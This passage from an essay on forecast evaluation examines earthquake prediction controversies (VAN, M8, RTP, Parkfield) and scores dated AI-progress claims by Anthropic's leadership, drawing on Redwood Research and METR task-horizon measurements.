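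The timing of the predictions suggests how earthquake clustering could have influenced them. Within limits of 11 days and 30 kilometres, one of the 29 predictions came before a matching earthquake and nine came after one. The group replied that a perfect method would also seem to follow earthquakes under such a test. This is partly true, because a predictor who foresees every earthquake in a burst will issue some predictions between earthquakes, but it does not explain why so few predictions came before one. Kagan suggested that the group may have read its electrical records differently when earthquakes were frequent. If people are readier to see a signal after an earthquake, they will issue more predictions when aftershocks are likely to fulfil them.

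The best way to test rules adjusted after the fact is to apply them to new data. Mulargia and Gasperini (1996), in *VAN*, applied their earlier rules to the VAN group's predictions from 1990 to 1992, changing only the area, which they reduced to match the group's smaller network. They found no significant link with later earthquakes, and the predictions again tended to follow earthquakes. This is stronger evidence than any rescoring of the predictions from 1987 to 1989, though the critics ran the test using their own version of the rules.

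Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*, called the evidence inconclusive because each evaluator had to make subjective decisions about what the method claimed. They thought objective testing would have to wait until the VAN group fully stated its method. The group disagreed in its *Reply to “The VAN earthquake predictions”* (1996), arguing that the main question was whether luck could explain its predictions and that other researchers had already tested this. Even if luck were an unlikely explanation, that would not show that the electrical signals were responsible, since someone who only knows about aftershocks can also predict earthquakes better than chance.

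Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake prediction evaluation standards applied to the VAN Method*, said that a method that issues alarms should come with a numerical description of what triggers an alarm, a numerical description of the earthquake it predicts, and a record of all past alarms. The VAN group said that it met the first two requirements, and complained that most of the participants in the debate had been chosen as critics. In 2011 the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting concluded that tests had failed to validate the group's optimistic claims.

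### Radio transmitters and natural time

The critics also doubted that the signals came from earthquakes. The group's station at Pirgos, the source of most of its predictions in the 1980s, stood over the buried grounding grid of a military radio transmitter. In 1998 Pham and colleagues matched one of the group's signals to digital transmissions from a military base. In 2002 they traced similar signals to other human sources and found that the group's criteria did not screen them out. An earlier Greek study had examined recordings from five periods when signals had supposedly preceded small earthquakes. In two cases the source was unrelated to earthquakes, and in the other three the researchers could not identify it.

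Another difficulty is that stress in the rock changes most during the earthquake itself. The commission noted that most of the electrical effects observed in Greece, Japan and Indonesia came as the seismic waves arrived or just after. Jackson argued that a believable precursor should also show up during the earthquake, and that VAN signals did not. This does not prove that every signal was artificial. The VAN group answered that faults conduct electricity well enough to carry a weak signal a hundred kilometres, and that in 2003 it had found long-range statistical patterns in its signals that man-made ones lacked.

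In 2001 the group introduced "natural time", a way of analysing a series of events by their order and ignoring the clock. If there are N events, the k-th is placed at χₖ = k/N and given a weight pₖ, its share of the total energy. The group then calculates the variance:

κ₁ = Σ pₖχₖ² − (Σ pₖχₖ)²

κ₁ is close to zero if one event has nearly all the energy, and about 0.083 if many events have equal energy. The group accepts an electrical disturbance as genuine when κ₁ is about 0.070, a value it associates with a system about to change state. It then applies the same formula to the small earthquakes that follow in the area. When 0.070 becomes the most common value across different parts of the area, the group expects a large earthquake within a few days to about a week.

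This addressed two of the old complaints by providing a numerical test for signals and a way to narrow the dates. The group also says it has posted all its alarms online in advance since 2006. It posted one on February 1, 2008, and a magnitude 6.9 earthquake, the strongest in Greece in decades, struck on February 14. By its own count, the group had reported signals before six of the seven earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more from 2001 to 2010. Gerassimos Papadopoulos, a Greek seismologist who sat on the commission, called the reports confusing and ambiguous and said none of the claimed successes was justified. Supporters of the method defended the predictions in the same journal issue. Posting an alarm online proves when the group made it, but people can still disagree about what it predicted.

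The dispute continued in 2020, when a review found that the updated method produced too many false alarms to be usable for prediction, and the group replied that the reviewer had misunderstood the method. Another 2020 study supported part of the newer theory, finding that low points in the fluctuations of κ₁ come before strong earthquakes more often than expected by chance. Both findings could be correct, since a sign can be more common before earthquakes and still often appear when none follows.

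### M8 and RTP alarms

Keilis-Borok's group used only earthquake catalogues. Its best-known method, M8, calculates several measures of small-earthquake activity in a large area, after removing aftershocks. When the measures together resemble patterns from before past large earthquakes, M8 issues an alarm, called a "time of increased probability", that typically lasts five years and can cover an area up to 1,000 kilometres across. The researchers fitted M8's many settings to past earthquakes, so its success on those earthquakes is little evidence that it can predict others. But unlike most people with a prediction method, they then issued alarms in advance for two decades.

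M8's developers did not always avoid the problem of multiple windows. They produced four versions of an alarm before the Loma Prieta earthquake struck California in October 1989. The first covered most of California and half of Nevada, and expired at the end of 1988. Another expired in July 1989, three months too early, while a version running into 1990 included the earthquake. The method looks better if you remember only the last version than if you count all four.

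The case for M8 rests on its worldwide record. In 1999 the group reported statistically significant results for large earthquakes. By mid-2010, according to the commission, M8 and related programs had beaten a reference forecast based on long-run earthquake rates in every test with more than ten target earthquakes. The probability gain was only 2 to 4. If a region normally has a 5% chance of a great earthquake in five years, an alarm with a gain of 3 raises the estimate to 15%. Between 30% and 70% of the alarms were false. Evacuating on that basis would make no sense, but supporters argue that a long, uncertain alarm can still justify cheaper steps, such as checking emergency plans.

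Even this small gain may be overstated. Large earthquakes are so rare that a few decades of records usually underestimate how often they happen, and a reference forecast that is too low makes any method look more skilful. The commission also noted that aftershocks left in the data might explain some of M8's apparent gain. Despite these doubts, M8 has better evidence than VAN, because its alarms came with fixed areas, dates and magnitudes.

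The group later developed RTP ("reverse tracing of precursors"), which is meant to give shorter alarms based on clusters of small earthquakes. After two apparent successes in 2003, in California and Japan, the group predicted an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more in an area of about 31,000 square kilometres in southern California by September 5, 2004. A state panel reviewed the prediction beforehand and recommended no special measures, because the method had produced too few predictions to be evaluated and was sensitive to its starting assumptions. The earthquake did not happen. The group then made a very similar prediction for the period up to August 14, 2005, which also failed.

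On September 6, 2004, everyone could agree that the first alarm had been false, because its terms were public and unambiguous. A claim that can be falsified like this is more useful than an unfalsifiable one, which no outcome can contradict. VAN's original one-to-one claim was falsifiable, but the later versions, with several time limits and distances and sometimes no end date, were much harder to test. A supporter could count an earthquake 100 kilometres away and three weeks late as a hit, while a critic counted it as a miss. The same thing happens when AI companies disagree over whether AGI has arrived. An unfalsifiable claim may go unrefuted for decades without being any more accurate than one that failed in its first year.

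Because the RTP alarms were on record, others could count them. A 2008 review of about 20 alarms found only two that could pass as hits, and one of those had a 60% chance of coming true anyway. The review concluded that RTP did not do significantly better than guessing from historical earthquake rates. That is easy to believe, since 20 alarms with an average chance of 10% each would produce about two hits by luck.

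## Dated claims by AI company leaders

The RTP group specified an area, a magnitude and an end date for each alarm, so everyone knew when one had failed. Leaders of AI companies often give a date too, but describe the event loosely. In March 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI would soon write 90% of code and that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027.

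### 90% of the code

Amodei made the first claim on March 10, 2025, in answer to a question about jobs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

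The deadline for the 90% claim was therefore September 10, 2025, at the latest. The twelve-month claim is almost impossible to prove wrong because Amodei used the word "may". If people had still written half of all code in March 2026, he could have answered that he had only called the other outcome possible. The 90% claim can be proved wrong, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant all the code in the world, he was wrong. Shortly after the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's own AI model, Claude, which graded the prediction F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that people put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better sources give similar numbers. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cites Microsoft's figure of about 30% from April 2025 and a study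 published in *Science* in January 2026. The study found that AI had written about 29% of recent Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and less in other countries. The worldwide share has probably risen since, but the prediction was about September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, lists the prediction as missed.

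Anthropic's own code has a fuller record. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of it before February 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50% in October 2025, a month after the deadline. Redwood, an AI safety research group, relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. A company spokesperson gave a range of 70–90% in January 2026, and Anthropic reported more than 80% for May. The figure for September 2026 was more than 90%, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's filing for its stock market listing. The May figure covers code that engineers have accepted into the shared codebase, while the September figure covers "contributions", which may not be quite the same. If the two are comparable,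 Anthropic reached 90% between eight and twelve months late.

The evidence is weaker for the leading AI companies as a group. Nolan quotes an OpenAI researcher and the head of Anthropic's coding tool, who both said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of their code, but engineers who announce this publicly are not a random sample of their companies. If OpenAI and the others are close behind Anthropic, the claim came true late for them as well.

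Amodei thought his prediction had come true on time. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research thought only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

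Amodei would be right if the count included scripts that programmers run once and throw away, most of which AI writes. Suppose a company's staff merge 1,000 lines of code, half of them written by AI, and also use 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts, all written by AI. AI has written 50% of the merged code but 90% of the total (4,500 of 5,000 lines). Redwood Research thought the real share at Anthropic was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code counted, though it doubted that most listeners had understood Amodei that way.

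| Which code | Share around the deadline | Latest share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | 20–40% | About 29% of US Python functions | Miss |
| Leading AI companies | About 50% at Anthropic | Over 90% at Anthropic | Probably a late hit |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 90% | Late hit |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Nearer 90% than 50% | Probably over 90% | Roughly a hit |

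Redwood Research also estimated how wrong Amodei was, taking the claim to be about merged code at Anthropic. "Three to six months" suggests a probability of about 65% that it would happen within six months and 35% that it would not. It did not, so someone who had put the chance of a miss at 80% gave the true outcome 2.3 times as much probability. Forecasters often measure such differences in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. By that measure, Amodei did worse by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits, which is a modest loss on one question. Redwood expected the claim to take 9 to 15 months to come true. Anthropic's figures suggest it took at least 14, so Redwood's estimate was, if anything, slightly optimistic too.

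Even if the forecast had clearly come true, it would not have shown how much faster the work was going. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by the third quarter the figure in the filing was over 45 times. This is not evidence of a 45-fold gain in useful work, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, and Anthropic itself calls lines of code an imperfect measure. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, which the company suspects is too high.

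### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic made the second claim in its advice to the White House, also in March 2025. By "powerful AI" it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can carry out long tasks on their own. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that the company's confidence varied between documents. Its blog post said "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, while the document it submitted said they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post cited an earlier essay in which Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. At the March 10 event, Amodei gave two to four years, with 70–80% confidence. That range runs to March 2029, so his forecast could still be right if powerful AI arrives later than the blog post predicted.

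Redwood Research took the blog post's date and wrote the missing criteria in late 2025. Powerful AI would have to be able to do three kinds of work with almost no human help:

- AI research and development, at least as fast as people could do it
- the scientific research that people can do remotely, in most companies and fields
- the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

If AI systems obviously cannot do these things by the start of July 2027, the claim is false. Anthropic had given no probability, so Redwood assumed it meant about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was about 6%, mainly because meeting that date would require much faster progress than existing trends.

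The post also asked what people should see along the way if Anthropic was right. Redwood worked backwards from a finished system in March 2027, speeding up the milestones of a published scenario to fit:

| By | What should be happening inside a leading AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast as without AI, and AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
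| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or virtually all AI research and development |

The evidence on speed favours Anthropic. Its staff estimated a fourfold gain in March 2026, well above the 1.8 in the table. But the estimate came from a survey of people's impressions, and METR warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

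Task length points to slower progress. By June 2026 METR had found that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle software tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. Redwood Research had proposed halving METR's figures to allow for the messier work inside a company, which gives about eight hours, the level the timeline required in March. By June the timeline required two weeks, or 80 working hours. The true figure may have been higher than METR could measure, but the result does not show that it was ten times higher.

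Anthropic has also begun to publish how much of its AI research and development Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Claude made these ratings itself, so outsiders should treat them with some caution. To meet the timeline, AI would have had to go from leading a quarter of the work in August to doing virtually all the research engineering by December.

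Progress has therefore been slower than Anthropic's date required, but faster than Redwood Research expected. Redwood had thought that December 2026 would look roughly like the March 2026 row of the table. The trend it relied on put 16-hour tasks at the end of the year, but they came at least six months earlier. Redwood had also said in advance that it would raise its 6% to perhaps 15% if, in June 2026, engineers were working three times as fast and AI was usually completing multi-week tasks. Anthropic's staff reported that speedup, but METR's tests did not show AI usually completing tasks that long. By Redwood's rule, the evidence from June supports a figure between 6% and 15%, still far below the 50% Redwood attributed to Anthropic.

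The deadline is seven months away, and neither outcome will settle who is the better forecaster. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, Redwood, which gave that outcome a 94% chance, will score 0.9 bits better than Anthropic, with its assumed 50%. If it has arrived, Anthropic will score 3.1 bits better, because Redwood gave that only a 6% chance.

### Writing the criteria first

Writing precise resolution criteria for AI forecasts takes a lot of work. Sempere reports in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI". When forecasters leave such a term vague, they end up predicting slightly different things. One compromise Sempere describes is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers, which takes more effort but depends less on any one definition.

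The 90% claim would have taken much less work to make testable. Amodei could have said that by September 10, 2025, AI would write at least 90% of the lines Anthropic's staff merged in a month, according to a count the company would publish. He might still have been wrong, but readers could have checked the claim against the published count instead of relying on private conversations.

### How far the earthquake comparison holds

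The VAN group's success rate could be 3% or 97%, depending on the limits used, and the meaning of "90 percent of the code" is just as flexible. Like the VAN group, Amodei later claimed success, and he had an interest in the answer and better access to the data than anyone checking it. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a broad trend over many years, but almost any miss on a claim about three to six months would fall within it.

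But chance cannot explain a correct forecast here, although it could explain successful earthquake predictions in Greece. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few percent to more than 90% in about 19 months, and anyone with access to the company's records could have followed the rise. A fair test compares such a claim with a forecast that extends the recent trend.

A forecast that comes true late is also more useful in AI than in earthquake prediction. If an earthquake strikes a year after a 22-day alarm, the alarm was useless, because an earthquake was likely to come at some point anyway. Someone who believed Amodei in March 2025 prepared about a year too early for something that did happen, at least at Anthropic. That was a smaller mistake than expecting AI to remain a minor aid to programmers for the next decade. The size of the error therefore matters, as well as whether the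 forecast came true on time. The middle of Amodei's range was four and a half months, and the actual time was 14 to 18 months, three to four times as long. If powerful AI took three to four times as long as the two years from March 2025 to March 2027, it would arrive between 2031 and 2033. One case is far too little to justify such a correction, but comparing a leader's past forecasts with the actual dates would show whether the forecasts are usually off by a similar factor.

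Leaders of AI companies also see systems months before the public does, and Amodei knew that some of his teams already relied heavily on AI. This private knowledge is a good reason to take such forecasts seriously, but it also makes them hard for outsiders to check.

### Incentives

Anthropic benefits when people expect AI to advance quickly. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company was preparing in November 2026 to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $56–63 billion before fees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. On that reading, forecasting powerful AI also means predicting that the company will succeed.

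None of this shows that Amodei was insincere. At the March 2025 event he said that progress might stop within months and that people might then laugh at him for ten years. A chief executive who hears most from the teams that use AI most can honestly overestimate the average. Incentives can also affect which mistakes a person corrects. After the Benioff interview, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* put the number in its headline without the words "on many teams". Amodei had less reason to correct this flattering mistake than he would have had to correct an embarrassing one.

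Redwood Research was more worried that Amodei would not admit it if his prediction failed than that he had been too bold. It gave little weight to his offhand remarks but trusted precise figures in Anthropic's official documents. The September 2026 figure is stronger evidence than the October 2025 interview because a company can be sued over false statements in a share offering. Redwood also worried that its criticism might discourage company leaders from making specific predictions, and said it would make an effort to praise those who made them.

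### A sceptical claim under the same rule

Sceptics make loosely worded claims too. One reader commented under Redwood Research's post on powerful AI that progress would probably reach a plateau by the end of 2025, "unless another architectural breakthrough achieves scale". This anti-alarm has a date but doesn't define a plateau. It failed if progress is measured by task length. According to Anthropic, its best model of early 2025 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, its model of a year later could do 12-hour tasks, and Mythos Preview soon reached at least 16 hours. The reader could still reply that some new technique in those models was the breakthrough. A fair judge would reject that reply for the same reason they would reject counting "many teams" as all of Anthropic.

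AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bet fellow researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This bet left less room for argument because the contest's organisers set the cutoff for gold. In 2025 the cutoff was 35 points out of 42, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35. AI Forecast Ledger grades Yudkowsky's claim a hit.

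## The Parkfield prediction

In 1985, American seismologists gave a 95% probability that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike before 1993 near Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California. The earthquake came on September 28, 2004. Like the Olympiad bet, the prediction left little room for argument about whether it had come true.

A claim with a probability is strictly a forecast, but people called this one the Parkfield prediction. William Bakun and Allan Lindh, two USGS seismologists, wrote it, and USGS (1985) announced on April 5 that state and federal panels had reviewed and accepted it. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, neither panel had approved an earthquake prediction before. The USGS and the state of California then each contributed a million dollars for instruments. They hoped to record the earthquake at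 close range and, if possible, to warn people up to three days ahead.

### Characteristic earthquakes and the 1934 exception

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) explained the pattern with a theory in which a fault consists of segments with fixed ends. Plate movement loads each segment steadily until it breaks, each time over about the same length and with about the same magnitude. Seismologists call these repeats characteristic earthquakes. If each one relieves the same amount of stress, they should come at regular intervals.

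Parkfield seemed an ideal example. To the north-west, the two sides of the fault creep past each other without large earthquakes. To the south-east, the fault is stuck and last moved in a great earthquake in 1857. Between them, a stretch of 20 to 25 kilometres appeared to break by itself about every 22 years. The earthquakes of 1934 and 1966 started at the same spot and had the same magnitude, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock.

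The intervals between the six earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. The first three are similar, and the last two would be too if the 1934 earthquake had come in 1944. Bakun and Lindh therefore treated 1934 as an exception. They proposed that Parkfield earthquakes normally happen when the stress reaches the fault's full strength, but that smaller earthquakes had set off the 1934 one a decade early, so in their model an earthquake could come early but never late. This explanation was possible, since a magnitude 5.0 earthquake did strike nearby 55 hours before the 1934 earthquake. But a similar one in 1975 set off nothing, and Bakun and Lindh conceded in an endnote that nobody knew why a smaller earthquake had set off a larger one only in 1934.

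They numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6, left out the fifth, and fitted a straight line to the other dates:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7n

For n = 7, the line gives early 1988. The five dates used in the fit all lie within about a year and a half of the line, so the calculated 95% margin was only 5.2 years either way, which is where "before 1993" came from. Fitting the same kind of line to all six dates gives a margin of about 17 years and a window that runs to the end of 1999. Leaving out one date made the prediction look about three times as precise.

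### How late the earthquake was

The 1985 paper also gives the average interval as 21.9 ± 3.1 years, and others repeated this as 22 ± 3. A reader could easily conclude that the next interval would probably be between 19 and 25 years. But the 3.1 describes how precisely five intervals fix the average. The intervals themselves vary much more. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

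s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)) ≈ 7.2 years

where xᵢ is each interval, x̄ is their average and n is 5. Dividing s by √5 gives the uncertainty of the average, which is about 3 years.

The wait from 1966 to 2004 lasted 38.25 years, 16.4 years longer than average. The intervals had a standard deviation of 7.2 years, so the earthquake was 2.3 standard deviations late. Someone who mistook the 3 years for the standard deviation would have calculated 5.5. If the intervals follow a bell curve, the chance of a delay of at least 2.3 standard deviations is about 1 in 90, and the chance of at least 5.5 is about 1 in 50 million. But five intervals give only a rough idea of the standard deviation, and allowing for that raises the 1 in 90 to about 1 in 20.

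Bakun and Lindh knew that the 95% figure was weakly supported. In an endnote, they called its significance "extremely limited" because the sample was so small. The same note gives 67% from a separate analysis, and 31% if Parkfield earthquakes strike at random times, once every 21.9 years on average. But the 95% window was in the main text, and the panels approved that figure.

Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, argued that a less contrived forecast would have given about 60%, plus or minus 20. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. At the start of 1985, 18.5 years had passed since the last earthquake, and by the start of 1993 it would be 26.5. If intervals follow a bell curve with an average of 21.9 years and a standard deviation of 7.2, about 32% are shorter than 18.5 years and 74% are shorter than 26.5. Since the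 earthquake had not happened by the start of 1985, its chance of coming before 1993 was (0.74 − 0.32) ÷ 0.68, or about 62%.

No earthquake came in the window, so the forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | Chance of an earthquake by 1993 | Chance of none | Bits behind random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line without 1934 | 95% | 5% | 3.8 |
| Bakun and Lindh's endnote | 67% | 33% | 1.1 |
| Savage's less contrived forecast | 60% | 40% | 0.8 |
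| Random timing | 31% | 69% | 0 |

One miss cannot show that 60% or 67% was wrong, but it is much stronger evidence against 95%. Savage was writing when most of the window had already passed without the predicted earthquake. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (Savage, 1993) also points out that the 95% range began in 1982, so part of it was already over when the prediction came out. A limit that allowed for this would have expired in October 1991, more than a year before the official one.

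The same reasoning could also be falsely reassuring. Savage calculated that it would have given a segment in the southern Santa Cruz Mountains only a 5% chance of breaking before mid-1993. That segment broke in October 1989, in the Loma Prieta earthquake.

### A regular pattern in a short record

All of these calculations assume that the six earthquakes are a fair sample of the fault's behavior. Kagan (1997) doubted this in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*. Even if earthquakes strike at random times and their sizes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law, a pattern like Parkfield's is likely to turn up somewhere, and seismologists will notice it. If only one stretch of fault in 50 would look this regular by luck, about four out of 200 would, and those are the ones people would study.

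The record also depends on which earthquakes are included. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, point out that a Californian network recorded only two of the six, and that the rest came from several kinds of catalogue without clear selection rules. Roeloffs and Langbein, in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, describe a search of historical sources that found two more candidates, in 1877 and 1908. Including them cuts the typical interval to about 13 years and removes most of the regularity. They were probably smaller than the others, which is a reason to exclude them, but there was also a case for excluding the 1934 earthquake.

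If magnitude 6 earthquakes are characteristic of Parkfield, Parkfield should have more of them than the Gutenberg-Richter law predicts from its smaller earthquakes. Kagan and colleagues found no surplus between 1967 and 2005, but that period contains only one magnitude 6 earthquake, which is too few to reveal one. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) cites an analysis by Sachs and others that found a discrepancy at Parkfield and attributed it to characteristic earthquakes, so the disagreement continues.

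Several models that make different predictions can also fit the same short series. In *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, González, Gómez and Pacheco added the 2004 earthquake, which raised the average interval to 24.6 years and the standard deviation to 9.25 years, and fitted five probability curves to the six intervals. All five fitted well and gave similar odds for the next few decades. But for very long waits, the yearly chance of an earthquake fell towards zero under one curve and rose towards certainty under another. People who extend short trends in AI, such as the growing length of the tasks it can complete, face the same difficulty.

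### What the instruments recorded

By the early 1990s, 21 networks of instruments monitored Parkfield for warning signs. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect the rock stretching or shrinking by about one part in a billion. Lasers measured distances across the fault to the nearest millimetre, and other instruments tracked well water, magnetic fields and slow movement on the fault.

The first apparent warning was a mistake. Two groups reported that small earthquakes had become less frequent from 1986. One group included Max Wyss, who later found the errors in the VAN group's earthquake list. Wyss and his colleagues took the decline as a sign that the main earthquake would come around 1990, and no later than March 1992. It did not come, and in 1992 USGS seismologists showed that changes in how they calculated magnitudes had produced the apparent decline.

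A magnitude 4.7 earthquake on October 20, 1992 raised the experiment to its highest alert level. The USGS and the state had agreed beforehand what that level meant, and the public received a warning of a 37% chance of the main earthquake within 72 hours. The main earthquake did not occur in that time, but an event with a 37% chance should fail to happen more often than not, so one false alarm is little evidence against the figure.

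By then many seismologists were asking whether it had been wise to put so many instruments in one place. The National Academies' *A Positron Named Priscilla* (1994) reports that on June 28 that year, leading seismologists were about to meet in Santa Cruz to review the experiment. That morning a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Landers, in southern California, where there were fewer instruments.

When the Parkfield earthquake finally came, most of the instruments were still running. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that they recorded nothing statistically unusual beforehand. CISN, the Californian seismic network, found no foreshocks above magnitude 0. Researchers concluded from the strain records that the rupture had probably begun on a patch less than 30 metres across, with less movement than in a magnitude 2.2 earthquake.

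This result is more informative than most failures to find a precursor. The instruments were close to the fault and had been running for years, so researchers knew what normal readings looked like. A magnitude 6 earthquake can evidently occur without any warning that such instruments can detect. One earthquake cannot show that all earthquakes lack warning signs, though, and the Parkfield earthquakes of 1934 and 1966 did have foreshocks.

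### Place, size and date

The prediction was right about the place and the size. The 2004 earthquake had a magnitude of 6.0, and Harris and Arrowsmith note that it stayed within the expected stretch of fault. But it started at the opposite end from the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, and broke mainly towards the north-west instead of the south-east. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, said that it therefore failed to match the prediction in character as well as in date, and that an earthquake fitting the general description could easily have happened by chance.

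How much credit Bakun and Lindh deserve for predicting the location depends on how often large earthquakes happen there anyway. Kagan estimated in 1997 that the chance of a random earthquake of magnitude 6 or above near Parkfield was less than 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of one between the 1985 announcement and September 2004 was below 18%, so they deserve real credit. If the average is one every 22 years, as the historical list suggests, the chance was nearly 60%, and they deserve much less.

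An official working group made a looser forecast in 1988, giving a chance of more than 90% that the earthquake would come before 2018. It did, but even if earthquakes came at random at the historical rate, the chance of one in 30 years would be about 75%.

Jackson and Kagan also complained that the 1985 prediction was too vague. Scientists had published several descriptions of the expected earthquake, and almost any earthquake from magnitude 5.5 to 7.5 with a long enough rupture would have fitted at least one. A borderline earthquake in 1991 could have caused a long argument. But no significant earthquake struck near Parkfield during the window, so the prediction failed under every description. The place and the closing date had been public for almost eight years, and nobody could change them afterwards.

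The failure was useful because it ruled out the claim that a Parkfield earthquake could not be late. It also counted against the common physical argument that a fault will break again once it has built up as much strain as it released last time. Ground measurements showed that Parkfield had reached that point long before 2004. An earthquake at nearby Coalinga in 1983 may have relieved some of the stress, but researchers estimated that this would delay the Parkfield earthquake by a few years at most, too little to explain the date.

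### Seismic gaps

The Parkfield experiment alone could not settle whether characteristic earthquakes exist, because one fault segment produces so few large earthquakes. Kagan warned in 1997 that the experiment would need many decades to give a statistically significant answer. Forecasting many segments at once would give an answer sooner.

Seismologists had already based forecasts on seismic gaps, which are fault segments that have gone a long time without a large earthquake. If characteristic earthquakes come at fairly regular intervals, these segments should be the most dangerous and those that broke recently should be the safest. Stuart Nishenko of the USGS published such forecasts for zones around the Pacific, covering 1989 to 1999. When other researchers compared gap forecasts with later earthquakes, they did worse than a reference forecast that assumed random timing.

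The assumption of fixed segments also failed in two of the largest earthquakes of recent decades, Sumatra in 2004 and Tohoku, Japan, in 2011. Each broke through several supposed boundaries between segments, so people who had taken those boundaries as limits would have underestimated how large an earthquake could be. Earthquakes also cluster, which makes another one more likely in the period after a large earthquake, when the gap theory implies that the region is safe.

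Kagan and colleagues wanted seismologists to abandon the theory, but they gave Nishenko "enormous credit" for stating it in a form that others could test. They suggested that its remaining supporters also make testable forecasts, for a region active enough to produce 15 to 20 relevant earthquakes within a few years.

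## AI 2027 and the extrapolation of task length

Bakun and Lindh extended a line through five earthquake dates to predict the next one. AI forecasters can extend a longer series, the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes these measurements. AI 2027, a well-known forecast from April 2025, draws on them and presents a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027.

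### How METR measures task length

METR starts with people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. An AI then attempts each task, usually six times. AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

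p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50% task horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points make β about 0.81, and the curve then gives:

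| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Of those that take a person about two hours, GPT-5 always completed roughly a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. METR also times people who are new to each task, so an employee who already knows the code might finish a two-hour task much faster.

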